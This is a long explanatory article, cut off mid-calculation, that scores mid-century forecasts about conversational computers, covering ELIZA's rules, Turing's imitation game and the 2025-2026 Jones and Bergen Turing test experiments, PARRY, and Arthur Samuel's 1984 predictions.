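# How well predictions from the 1950s to the 1980s about conversational computers held up

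## What was forecast, and how an old forecast can be scored

A conversational computer is a machine that exchanges ordinary language with a person, by typing or by voice. Between 1950 and the mid-1980s, computer scientists, psychiatrists, expert panels and critics forecast when such machines would arrive, what people would use them for and how they would affect their users. As of December 2026, there is enough evidence to check most of those forecasts. The predicted dates were usually too early, in several cases by decades. Predictions about uses were more accurate, as millions of people now work with these machines, confide in them and treat some of them as friends. Evidence on social effects is more recent and more limited, but the worry that people would believe too much of a talking machine came true with some of the earliest ones.

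In 1950, before anyone had built a program that could converse, Turing forecast a machine that would pass for human. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published ELIZA, which ran on a shared mainframe and replied through an electric typewriter. Hand-written rules remained the usual approach for decades, until programs that learn from text overtook them. The best known of these, ChatGPT, opened to the public in late 2022, and by the end of 2025 almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

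A forecast about conversational computers can make a claim about timing (when the machine will exist), use (what people will do with it) or social effect (what it does to them). Old forecasts often combine these claims, but it helps to score them separately because each needs different evidence. A dated event is enough to settle a claim about timing. A claim about use requires evidence that large numbers of people actually do the thing. Claims about social effect are harder to score, because people who turn to a machine for company may have been lonely before they started. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a small share of users of companion apps, which are chatbots that people buy or use mainly as a friend, partner or confidant, show patterns of increased loneliness. That pattern alone doesn't show whether the apps caused the loneliness. A randomised trial,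 which assigns people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group, can give better evidence of the cause.

### How ELIZA and a language model produce a reply

ELIZA is a rule-based program whose replies come from patterns and rules that a person wrote by hand. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program scans a typed sentence from left to right for keywords and uses the rules for the highest-ranking one. Each keyword has its own decomposition rules, which are templates for cutting a sentence into numbered pieces. Each decomposition rule has a list of reassembly rules, which build a reply from a stock phrase and some of the pieces. All these rules are stored in a script separate from the program, so a new script gives a new kind of conversation. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers.

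Take the sentence "My mother takes care of me", from the conversation that Weizenbaum printed. The keyword is "my". As it scans, the program also swaps first and second person, so the text it goes on to process is "your mother takes care of you". The script tags "mother" as a family word. One decomposition rule for "my" is

`(0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0)`

where each 0 stands for any number of words, including none. The rule fits any sentence in which a family word comes somewhere after "your". It cuts this one into five pieces: nothing, "your", nothing, "mother", and "takes care of you". The reassembly rule is

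`(WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY 5)`

which means the stock phrase followed by piece five. The typewriter prints "Who else in your family takes care of you". All the program holds about mothers is the tag.

Weizenbaum's published script gives this template four reassembly rules, and the program works through them in turn so that it doesn't repeat itself. All four appear in the printed conversation, in order. The program had already used "Tell me more about your family" to answer the user's previous sentence, about getting along with a mother. When a sentence contains no keyword, the program falls back on a remark such as "Please go on", or on something it stored earlier. It uses stored material when the user types the single word "Bullies", which is not in the script, and it responds with a question about whether that has anything to do with a boyfriend the user mentioned near the start. Weizenbaum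 pointed out in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967) that, apart from this last reply, every response depends only on the sentence just before it, and that the reader supplies any other continuity.

Weizenbaum could leave out almost all knowledge of the world because he cast the program as a therapist. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", nobody concludes that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. The printed conversation also seems to be a genuine sample of the program's output. According to *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), researchers found the original code in Weizenbaum's archives and got it running again, and with the 1966 script it followed the published dialogue except in two places.

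A language model is a program that learned to produce text from very large amounts of writing, rather than by following a script. It uses a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. In training, the network predicts the next word of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly when the prediction is wrong. After a huge number of these adjustments, the network can continue almost any text, including a conversation, one word at a time. Most current models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism gives more influence to the words that matter most for the meaning of the passage. Given "My mother takes care of me", a language model might produce a question about whether the writer is ill, even though no programmer wrote a rule about mothers and illness.

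The drawback is that nobody can point to the line that produced the reply, as Weizenbaum could. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that developers don't understand how their models do most of what they do. In one experiment, researchers found that a model writing a rhyming couplet already represented the rhyme word, "rabbit", before it began the second line, though they had set out to show that it doesn't plan ahead. When they suppressed that word inside the network, the line ended in "habit" instead.

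A critic who argued that nobody could ever write enough rules to cover ordinary conversation may have been right about programs like ELIZA, but the argument would barely apply to a machine that learns without handwritten rules.

### Rules for scoring

Few old forecasts include a test, so a scorer has to supply a scoring criterion, a stated condition that events must meet for the forecast to count as fulfilled. The timing error is the number of years between the predicted date and the date when events met the criterion.

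How late a forecast was, or whether it came true at all, can depend on how its wording is read. In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, said that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The forecast was thirty years late if beating the champion is enough, but it has never come true if the computer must hold the title, since only people compete for it. Simon said in the same talk that a computer would write music that critics would accept as having considerable aesthetic value. He didn't specify which critics or how many, so it is better to score that claim with a range of dates than a single year.

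Scoring a forecast requires separate dates for the first prototype and for mass use. ELIZA could hold a crude conversation in 1966, and ChatGPT reached the public 56 years later. Someone who forecast in 1970 that people would talk over their troubles with a computer within ten years was predicting something that had already happened if "people" meant a few visitors to a laboratory, and was more than forty years too early if it meant the general public. ELIZA is also an awkward case because Weizenbaum wasn't trying to launch anything. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he built it as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, and that it became famous as the first chatbot by accident. The word "chatbot" dates only from the mid-1990s.

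Forecasters also change their minds. The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the most difficult problems of science in about 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. These forecasts should be scored separately, and the later one shouldn't improve the score of the earlier one.

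A forecast's reasoning should be scored separately from its date, because the reasoning can be sound even when the date is wrong. In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation, Simon wrote that it would be surprising if nobody had duplicated the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade. That prediction failed badly. But the essay also argued that what machines *can* do doesn't settle what people will use them for. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, firms will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though the computer is faster than both. Economists call this comparative advantage. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that the essay's predictions about work had held up remarkably well.

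Verdicts on old forecasts can also go out of date. Langlois concluded in 2002 that it would still make economic sense to build machines as "idiots-savants", each suited to some well-defined task. But the systems that almost a billion people were using by the end of 2025 are general-purpose, and the leading ones write software and pass licensing exams in law and medicine. A score given in December 2026 may also need correcting later.

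### Which forecasts survive, and in what form

The old forecasts available for scoring are a skewed sample. The most useful check on this is a study by Muehlhauser (2016) for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Muehlhauser went through several histories of AI and traced many published predictions to their original sources. The study covers human-level AI in general, not just conversation, but its warnings apply to forecasts about conversation too.

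Most early publications in the field gave no opinion on how fast it would move. Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to say so in print. The collection of 65 individual predictions that the study examined may also be unrepresentative, since its compilers probably gathered the ones that were easy to find. Only five of the 65 came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971, and a few confident people have come to represent a whole generation.

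An exchange at a 1961 panel discussion illustrates the kind of forecast that is rarely quoted now. Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, was ready to bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, asked how long everyone would have to wait, and added, "Will I live so long?" Pierce said he didn't know what was going to happen, which was sensible but unlikely to be quoted. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, easily described function. He gave no date, but his suggestion is a better rough sketch of a neural network than most of what people now quote from the period.

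This doesn't show that many AI scientists were privately sceptical. Muehlhauser looked for more pessimistic forecasts by AI scientists and didn't find any in the time available, but a lack of forecasts is weak evidence for or against private scepticism.

Some widely quoted forecasts may never have been made. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected, in three to eight years, "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied having said it. The historian Pamela McCorduck reports a long written rebuttal, another historian, Daniel Crevier, reports a letter denouncing the article, and Minsky called the quotation "made up" in an interview published in 1997. Minsky had an interest in denying it, and Muehlhauser had not found a copy of the rebuttal. But the article is unreliable in other respects. Darrach misspelled the name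 of his subject, the robot Shakey, as "Shaky" throughout, and called Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". He also wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions, when in Crevier's account it could barely manage a straight corridor.

Despite this, the website AIWS.net repeats the line as Minsky's in its series *This week in The History of AI*, which also calls the robot "Shakey the Dog".

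Even if the magazine misrepresented Minsky, he was not a cautious forecaster. In 1967 he wrote, under his own name, that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". That forecast was too optimistic, and it is the one to score because it is undisputed and has a rough date.

Simon's most famous line is genuine, but it is usually quoted without the sentence that follows it. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing "any work that a man can do". The headline of another entry in that series quotes the line alone. In the original, the next sentence begins with "Economically" and lists the jobs in which people would keep their greatest comparative advantage, including some kinds of manual work on rough ground and services that depend on meeting face to face. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that Simon may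 not have been forecasting human-level machines.

That reading is probably too kind. Comparative advantage still applies when machines are better than people at everything, as the example of the stenographers shows. And in the essay on the corporation, Langlois quotes Simon as expecting, in much less than twenty-five years, the technical means to replace "any and all human functions in organizations". So the claim about what machines could do was as bold as it sounds, and by 1980 it had plainly failed. Taken literally, with nursing and roofing included, it is still unfulfilled in December 2026. The missing sentences do change the forecast about how machines would be used. Simon expected people to go on working alongside them, and to keep their jobs longest in areas such as those where the point is to deal with another person. Conversational computers have begun to test that last expectation.

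## Turing's forecast of a machine that passes for human

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program a computer to pass for human, some of the time, in a short typed conversation. He also predicted that by the end of the century a person would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". The forecast about conversation came true around 2025, roughly 25 years late, but the one about how people speak has not come true yet.

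### The imitation game and its pass mark

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. In the original version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. In the version people usually play now, called the Turing test, a questioner exchanges text with a person and a machine and must say which is which.

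The interrogator can ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample dialogue, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge ("I never could write poetry") and solves a simple chess problem. The witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and gives an answer that is 100 too low.

Turing's forecast is unusually easy to score because it includes a number. He wrote that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the witnesses correctly after five minutes of questioning. The machine therefore has to fool interrogators at least 30 per cent of the time. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) interprets the passage the same way. This threshold is well short of parity, the point at which interrogators choose the machine as often as the person, since interrogators who guessed at random would be wrong 50 per cent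 of the time. If 40 of every 100 interrogators spotted the machine with certainty and the other 60 guessed, about 30 would be wrong, which would be enough to meet Turing's forecast.

Most people who talk about passing the test have parity in mind. In his introduction to Turing's paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland points out a less familiar standard, in which the game between the man and the woman sets the pass mark. Turing replaced "Can machines think?" with the question of whether interrogators go wrong as often with the machine as they do when a man imitates a woman. If men are bad at imitating women, the pass mark could be below 50 per cent. The experiments described below did not include that comparison, so they can be scored only against the 30 per cent mark and parity.

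Two years after the paper, Turing gave a much later date for what seems to be a harder task, in the January 1952 BBC radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* As the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance in a test with "no questions barred", a phrase used by the mathematician Max Newman, who also took part. The setup was also different, with a jury that judges many times and a machine that has to fool a "considerable proportion" of its members.

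Proudfoot calls it a myth that Turing predicted a machine would pass his test around the year 2000. That is right if passing means parity, since Turing forecast only that the machine would fool interrogators 30 per cent of the time. But he doesn't seem to have abandoned the earlier date. According to The Aperiodical (2018), a mathematics website, he repeated the end-of-century forecast in a BBC talk in May 1951, only eight months before the remark about 100 years. He more likely had two levels of difficulty in mind than added half a century to his estimate in that time.

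### Memory, labour and the child machine

Turing's forecast was for a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion bits. He defined storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, which is its memory in bits. The computer then running at Manchester had a capacity of about 165,000 bits.

Turing based his figure of a billion bits on a guess about the brain. Estimates of its capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. He favoured the lower end and thought that people used only a small fraction of that capacity for the higher kinds of thinking. For comparison, he put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at two billion bits.

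As a forecast about hardware, this did well. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, about as much memory as a good home computer had in 2000. What was missing was a program that could use it to hold a convincing conversation. The programs that eventually managed it were much bigger. One of them, Meta's language model Llama 3.1, has 405 billion weights in the version that researchers tested. At 16 bits per weight, a common format, the memory it needs is

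405 × 10^9 × 16 ≈ 6.5 × 10^12 bits

or about 6,500 times Turing's figure. That is within the range of estimates he gave for the whole brain. It doesn't prove that a billion bits is too few, because the researchers were looking for models that did well and not for the smallest one that would do.

Turing was more clearly wrong about speed. He thought it was "probably not necessary" to make computers faster. But Llama 3.1 does about 405 billion multiplications, one for each of its weights, to produce each word or piece of a word. At a thousand multiplications a second, a generous figure for a 1950 computer, a single word would take nearly thirteen years.

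He expected the main difficulty to be writing the program. Turing could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job. The arithmetic works if they take no days off:

60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10^9

This is enough to fill the memory, provided, as he put it, that "nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

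Turing wanted a faster method, so he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the starting program would be short. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, alter the design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, but expected it to go faster because the experimenter could trace a weakness to its cause. Rewards and punishments would form part of the teaching, but each carries so little information that the machine would also need to take instruction in some language.

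Turing's proposal to build a machine that learns is the part of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" that has held up best. Language models do learn instead of following a script, and Arthur Samuel of IBM later agreed that conversation would have to be learned. Turing also wrote that the teacher of such a machine would "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", which is a fair description of language model developers today.

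*Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024) accepts that language models can pass but argues that they are not the machines Turing had in mind. Turing imagined a machine that would develop as a child does and use roughly as little energy as a human brain. Language models need enormous computing power and learn inefficiently, from far more language than a child needs to learn to hold a conversation.

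Gonçalves also quotes a 1951 talk in which Turing said it would be cheating for the teacher to arrange the machine's experiences so that it automatically built itself into "a previously intended form". Turing considered this almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. By that standard, ELIZA would be no evidence of machine intelligence however many people it fooled, because it replies from rules that Weizenbaum wrote. Gonçalves thinks language models come close enough to what Turing wanted, since nobody programmed their replies in advance. That seems right about how they learn to use language, though companies also deliberately train them to behave in particular ways.

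### The experiments by Jones and Bergen

The best evidence on Turing's forecast about conversation comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who ran the test at the University of California San Diego. They released their first results on 31 March 2025 in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026 and adds an experiment with longer conversations.

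For the five-minute experiments, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw a split screen with two conversations, one with a person and one with a machine, and could send messages of up to 300 characters. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which witness was human. The machine's replies arrived after a short delay that depended on their length, so that their speed wouldn't reveal which witness was the machine. The researchers analysed 1,023 games.

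The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, along with Llama 3.1 and a version of ELIZA. Some of the language models received only basic instructions, which told them to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that they were human and gave them the rules of the game and some recent news. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA was included to check that interrogators were paying attention. If they couldn't tell ELIZA from a person, a high score for a language model would mean very little.

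The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human, and compares it with both marks.

| Machine | Chosen as human | Turing's 30% mark | Parity (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Five minutes* | | | |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | Met | Met |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | Met | Met |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | Met | Missed |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | Met | Missed |
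| ELIZA | 23% | Missed | Missed |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | Missed | Missed |
| *Fifteen minutes* | | | |
| GPT-5 with persona | 59% | Met | Met |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | Met | Met |
| ELIZA | 17% | Missed | Missed |

GPT-4.5 with the persona is the clearest case. Interrogators in both groups chose it significantly more often than they chose the real person. The result for Llama 3.1 is less secure, because its overall 56 per cent combines 65 per cent among the Prolific workers with 45 per cent among the students. Jones and Bergen count it as a pass because neither figure is significantly below 50 per cent. The study was sensitive enough to show that ELIZA fell significantly below 50 per cent, whereas a small or careless study could fail to show this for almost any machine.

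The choice of threshold matters most for the models without a persona. They fall well short of parity but meet Turing's 30 per cent overall. Among the students alone they fall below it, with 28 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 26 per cent for Llama 3.1. Turing didn't say who the "average interrogator" was, so whether these models fulfil his forecast depends on which interrogators are counted.

ELIZA also came surprisingly close to Turing's mark of 30 per cent. Among the Prolific workers it won 20 of its 73 games, or 27 per cent, and two more wins would have taken it past the mark. Some interrogators took ELIZA for the human because it was nothing like the AI they knew, and one wrote "I don't think AI would be so rude". Nobody could have reasoned that way before people were used to polite chatbots, so the result doesn't mean that the forecast nearly came true in 1966. It does suggest that 30 per cent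 is a low bar when the judges are ordinary people in a hurry.

Jones and Bergen ran the longer experiment because five minutes might be too short to identify a machine. 205 Prolific workers played 396 games, each lasting the full fifteen minutes, and a typical conversation had nearly three times as many messages as before. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. As before, both language models passed, and people couldn't reliably identify them. Among Prolific workers in the two experiments, Llama 3.1 dropped from 65 to 56 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. The extra time did help people identify ELIZA, a program from 1966, which dropped from 27 to 17 per cent.

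The obvious objection is that GPT-4.5 relied on the persona, since its score halves without it. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. Turing would probably have allowed the persona too, as he said in the 1952 discussion that the computer could use "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". But the models needed people to tell them which tricks would work. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test* that they can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that would take.

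Nobody has yet shown how these models would do in harder versions of the test, such as one that lasts several hours or one against experts in AI or psychology who have money at stake.

### When a machine first passed

Several programs before GPT-4.5 have some claim to have passed. The earliest serious candidate is PARRY, which the Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and colleagues built to simulate a patient with paranoia. It searched each sentence for signs that the interviewer meant harm. An insult raised its score for anger, a threat raised its score for fear, and both raised its score for mistrust. The program used all three scores to choose a reply from prewritten lists. When a psychiatrist asked how it liked the hospital, it replied, "I don't communicate very much with others."

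In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...* (1972), Colby and Hilf had eight psychiatrists interview both PARRY and a real patient by teletype. They then mailed pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and 100 computer scientists, and asked which interview was with the machine. Of the 41 psychiatrists who answered, 21 were right, as were 32 of the 67 computer scientists who answered. On percentages alone, both groups did about as well as they would have by guessing.

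But PARRY doesn't count as having passed Turing's test, because the judges only read transcripts and couldn't ask questions. The psychiatrists who did ask the questions didn't know that one of the patients was a program, so they had no reason to try to expose it. Paranoia also gave the program an excuse for evasive or irrelevant replies, much as the role of therapist did for ELIZA. Colby and Hilf didn't consider the result a pass either, and wrote that their model would not pass if expert judges did the interviewing themselves.

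The Loebner Prize, a contest that began in 1991, had live judges converse with programs. Each year it gave an award to the most humanlike program, even if it didn't pass for human. In the first few years the organisers also limited each conversation to one topic, which made the test much easier. Nobody ever won the larger prizes reserved for a program the judges couldn't tell from a person.

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed Turing's test. It had persuaded 10 of 30 judges, or 33 per cent, that it was human in five-minute conversations. The program pretended to be a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its odd English and the gaps in its knowledge. Many critics called this a cheat, but Proudfoot notes that Turing's remark about tricks would allow a machine to pretend to be a foreigner. She still denies that it passed. If the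 standard is parity, she is right. But 33 per cent is enough under the literal wording of the 1950 forecast, so Goostman has a real claim to have met it. If two more judges had identified the program correctly, it would have fallen short.

In 2024, researchers reported a stronger result for GPT-4, which interrogators judged to be human 54 per cent of the time when it played a persona. This was a two-party test, in which the interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether it is a person. In their journal paper, Jones and Bergen explain that this format is easier for the machine because the interrogator can't compare the witness with a real person and doesn't know how many of the witnesses are machines. A trusting interrogator may therefore call almost everyone human. In three-party tests, interrogators had correctly identified older language models as machines more than 90 per cent of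 the time.

Turing's forecast came true somewhere between 2014 and 2025, 14 to 25 years late. The later date deserves more weight because the 2025 experiments were the first controlled tests in which a machine reached parity in the three-party game. They also involved hundreds of games, while the 2014 test had 30 judges.

Turing's 1952 remark is harder to score. "At least 100 years" means no earlier than 2052. If the test is fifteen minutes with an ordinary interrogator who can ask anything, machines passed it in 2025, and the forecast was at least 27 years too late. By that standard, his 1950 forecast was too early by about the same amount. If he meant a long examination by people determined to expose the machine, the 1952 forecast is still open.

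### What passing the test measures

Turing expected interrogators to ask about poetry, arithmetic and chess. But in the five-minute experiments, interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games, asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50 per cent, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often cited the witness's style of writing. Interrogators who cited the witness's ignorance of something any AI would know were among those most often correct.

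Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, and that this is no longer the same as how intelligent it is. More exactly, it measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person. This explains how interrogators could judge GPT-4.5 to be human more often than they did real people. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done better if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old, as GPT-4.5 was.

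"Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" rejects the idea that the models won through superficial tricks. It argues that tricks alone couldn't make a machine seem more human than half of the people it competes with, which parity requires. But much of the difference between failing and passing came from style, since the persona instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing what the model knew or how well it could reason. Fluency was clearly necessary too, because slang alone wouldn't have been enough for ELIZA.

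It is less clear whether passing is evidence of thinking. Copeland argues that Turing offered a criterion for thinking, not a definition. A machine that thought very differently from people would be recognizable in conversation and fail, so passing can't be necessary for thinking. It might still be sufficient, but Jones says in Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* that passing is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of intelligence.

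One old argument that a machine could pass Turing's test without thinking is weakened by how much memory the machine would need. In 1956 Claude Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy imagined a machine with a stored reply to every possible conversation. It would pass by looking up the answers, and nobody would say that it was thinking. Copeland responds that no such machine could exist in the real world, and that Turing only needed his criterion to work there. Gonçalves cites an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber that a memory using the information capacity of the entire known universe could keep up a conversation for less than a minute. So a machine that lasts for fifteen minutes must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

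For his 1980 objection, the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room and following written instructions for answering Chinese characters with other Chinese characters. People outside would think he knew Chinese, though he would not understand a word. Searle assumed that the replies would be perfect, so no result from an imitation game, including GPT-4.5's, could count against his argument.

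Some scholars think it is a mistake to run the test at all. Gonçalves points out that Turing kept changing the details of the game, and argues that he meant it as a thought experiment. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) takes his talk of "doing the experiment" to mean building a machine that can learn. Jones reads Turing's paper more literally, as suggesting that people might one day run the game. Whatever Turing intended, his forecast can be checked because it includes a date, a time limit and a percentage.

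### Whether people say that machines think

Turing also predicted that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This forecast should count as correct only if people commonly spoke this way and others did not object.

A poll would be a good way to score this forecast, which is about what people say and expect others to say, although Turing called it absurd to use a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think. The poll would have to ask about thinking in particular, because a person can believe that a chatbot thinks, or understands a question, without believing that it is conscious. Turing himself said that there was a mystery about consciousness, but that his question could be answered without solving it. A poll that found widespread belief in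 conscious chatbots would also not show whether people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, because people can still dispute a common belief.

People now write about machines more as Turing predicted they would. After the 1952 broadcast, some BBC listeners objected that thinking was "the God-given prerogative of man". In 2024, Gonçalves stated plainly in a scientific article that the intelligence of language models grows as they learn from experience.

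But people who say such things still expect an argument. Copeland's 2004 introduction describes a debate over the test that "still rages", so the forecast had failed at its deadline. In 2025, Popular Science explained why Turing would call a machine that passed the test intelligent, then immediately warned that modern readers might recoil from the idea. Jones and Bergen's 2026 paper treats the intelligence of language models as unsettled, and cites a count of more than 800 claims and counterarguments about the test. These are the views of academics and journalists, and the wider public may disagree less, but Turing's forecast was about "general educated opinion", which is still divided as of December 2026, 26 years after his deadline.

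## Samuel's forecast of free conversation with computers by 1984

In 1963 Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who wrote the first well-known checkers program that learned, predicted that by 1984 computers would be small, cheap and fast, would learn from experience, and would "converse freely with their masters". In 1983, aged 81 and working at Stanford, he reviewed these predictions in a conference talk, *AI, Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*. He had been right about the hardware but badly wrong about conversation, which reached the general public only in 2022, 38 years after his date. He also said in the talk that computers would have to learn to converse, which is how they eventually came to do it.

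### How Samuel marked his own forecast

Samuel had misjudged a date before. In the late 1940s, he and his colleagues at the University of Illinois had too little money to build the computer they wanted. They planned to build a simpler one in a few months, have it play checkers the next spring against the winner of a world championship match in a nearby town, and use the publicity to raise more money. In the 1983 talk, Samuel said of this plan, "How naive can one be?" When he left for IBM in 1949, he had a checkers program of sorts but no computer to run it on.

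At IBM he got the program running and made it learn. It scored a position with a weighted sum of features of the board, such as how many pieces each side had. When this score disagreed with what the program found by looking several moves ahead, it adjusted the weights.

Samuel published his forecast for 1984 in *The Banishment of Paper-Work*, a 1964 article that *AI Magazine* reprinted in 1983. In its opening paragraph, he hoped that his time scale would turn out better than that of Charles Babbage, who designed a computer in the 1830s, about a century before anyone built one. The table lists Samuel's main predictions and the marks he gave them in 1983.

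| Forecast for 1984 | Samuel's mark in 1983 |
|---|---|
| Computers 100 to 1,000 times as fast | Met |
| Large memories | Met |
| About a hundredth of the volume | Met ("just about right") |
| Much cheaper | Met (by a factor of about 1,000) |
| Small personal computers that also serve as terminals | Broadly met |
| Computers that learn from their experience | Failed |
| Computers that converse freely | Failed |

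Samuel judged his own forecast fairly, though a little generously on speed. In an April 1983 draft of the talk, *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, he named the IBM PC and the Cray supercomputer as machines in the predicted range. The Cray was fast enough to qualify, but the PC carried out only a few hundred thousand simple instructions a second, about as many as a large IBM computer of the early 1960s, though it fit on a desk and sold for roughly a thousandth of the price. By August Samuel had dropped both names and said that current machines "bracket" the range, which is easier to defend.

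Samuel predicted the machines of 1984 much better than the services people would use them for. He wrote in the draft that he had "completely missed the mark" only in his predictions about AI, but other predictions in his 1964 article had not come true by 1983 either. In that article, which Gizmodo's *This IBM Scientist Predicted Netflix Before The Internet Even Existed* quotes at length, he predicted that people in 1984 would use a remote terminal to watch any film ever made or look up the previous day's tin production in Bolivia, and that libraries for books would survive only as museums. Later in the same draft, he moved the predicted date for the data banks to 2004 and admitted to doubts about the end of libraries.

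Samuel gave his own criterion for judging the two failures, learning and conversation. He meant that by 1984 a lack of understanding would no longer prevent people from using them on real problems, even if researchers didn't understand everything about them. By that standard, machine learning arrived well before conversation. Banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques in the later 1990s, so the forecast about learning was perhaps fifteen years too early. Under a stricter reading, which requires a computer to keep learning from its own experience as people use it, the forecast is still mostly unfulfilled. A typical chatbot's weights stay fixed during a conversation, and developers can only apply what they learn from that conversation to a later version.

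### Conversation as a learning problem

In 1983, Samuel still thought he had picked the right two obstacles. He now believed they were closely connected, and that progress in conversation would not come "until it is treated as a learning problem".

Researchers had put a lot of work into communication between people and computers, building menus, programs that asked questions to narrow down what the user might say, and systems for recognising speech and interpreting sentences. In the April draft, Samuel called much of this work palliative, meaning that it helped but didn't solve the underlying problem. He asked his audience to think about how a child learns to talk. Nobody asks how to store in the child's brain all the information it will need for talking, he argued, yet most programmers approached the computer that way. Turing had suggested something similar with his child machine.

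This view was unfashionable at the time. Samuel quoted the statement in the *Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, a standard reference work, that "learning is not noticeable in AI systems". The handbook's long discussion of research on learning gave what he called an embarrassing amount of space to his own work from twenty years earlier. Commercial excitement was about expert systems, programs into which people transferred a specialist's knowledge by hand. Samuel thought this was often good engineering but drew people away from research. He also blamed graduate students who needed quick theses and sponsors who wanted quick results. He had objected when ARPA, the US military's research agency, gave speech recognition five years, because he thought it needed ten.

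Samuel was largely right about the method, as language models have shown. They learn from wrong predictions in a way loosely similar to how his checkers program learned. Developers then train them further on examples of good replies and on people's judgements of which of two replies is better.

Samuel was less successful at picking the kind of learning that would matter. He discussed four kinds: rote learning, learning by being told, learning from examples and learning by analogy. He thought learning from examples already received enough attention, and he wanted more work on analogy and on being told. His model for learning by being told was the Advice Taker, a program John McCarthy had proposed that would turn general advice into rules for its own behaviour. Language models came mainly from learning from examples, and their ability to take advice was largely a by-product. When Jones and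 Bergen told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person, they were doing roughly what McCarthy had in mind.

Samuel also underestimated how much computing power the method would need. In 1962 he had suspected that existing machines could already outperform people at most mental tasks if programmers were clever enough, and in 1983 he said that a telephone translation system was technically feasible "if we only knew how". But knowing how would not have been enough. Training the largest version of Llama 3.1, one of the models that passed Turing's test, took about 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Cray X-MP, the leading supercomputer of 1983, could do at most about 400 million a second:

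3.8 × 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^8) ≈ 9.5 × 10^16 seconds

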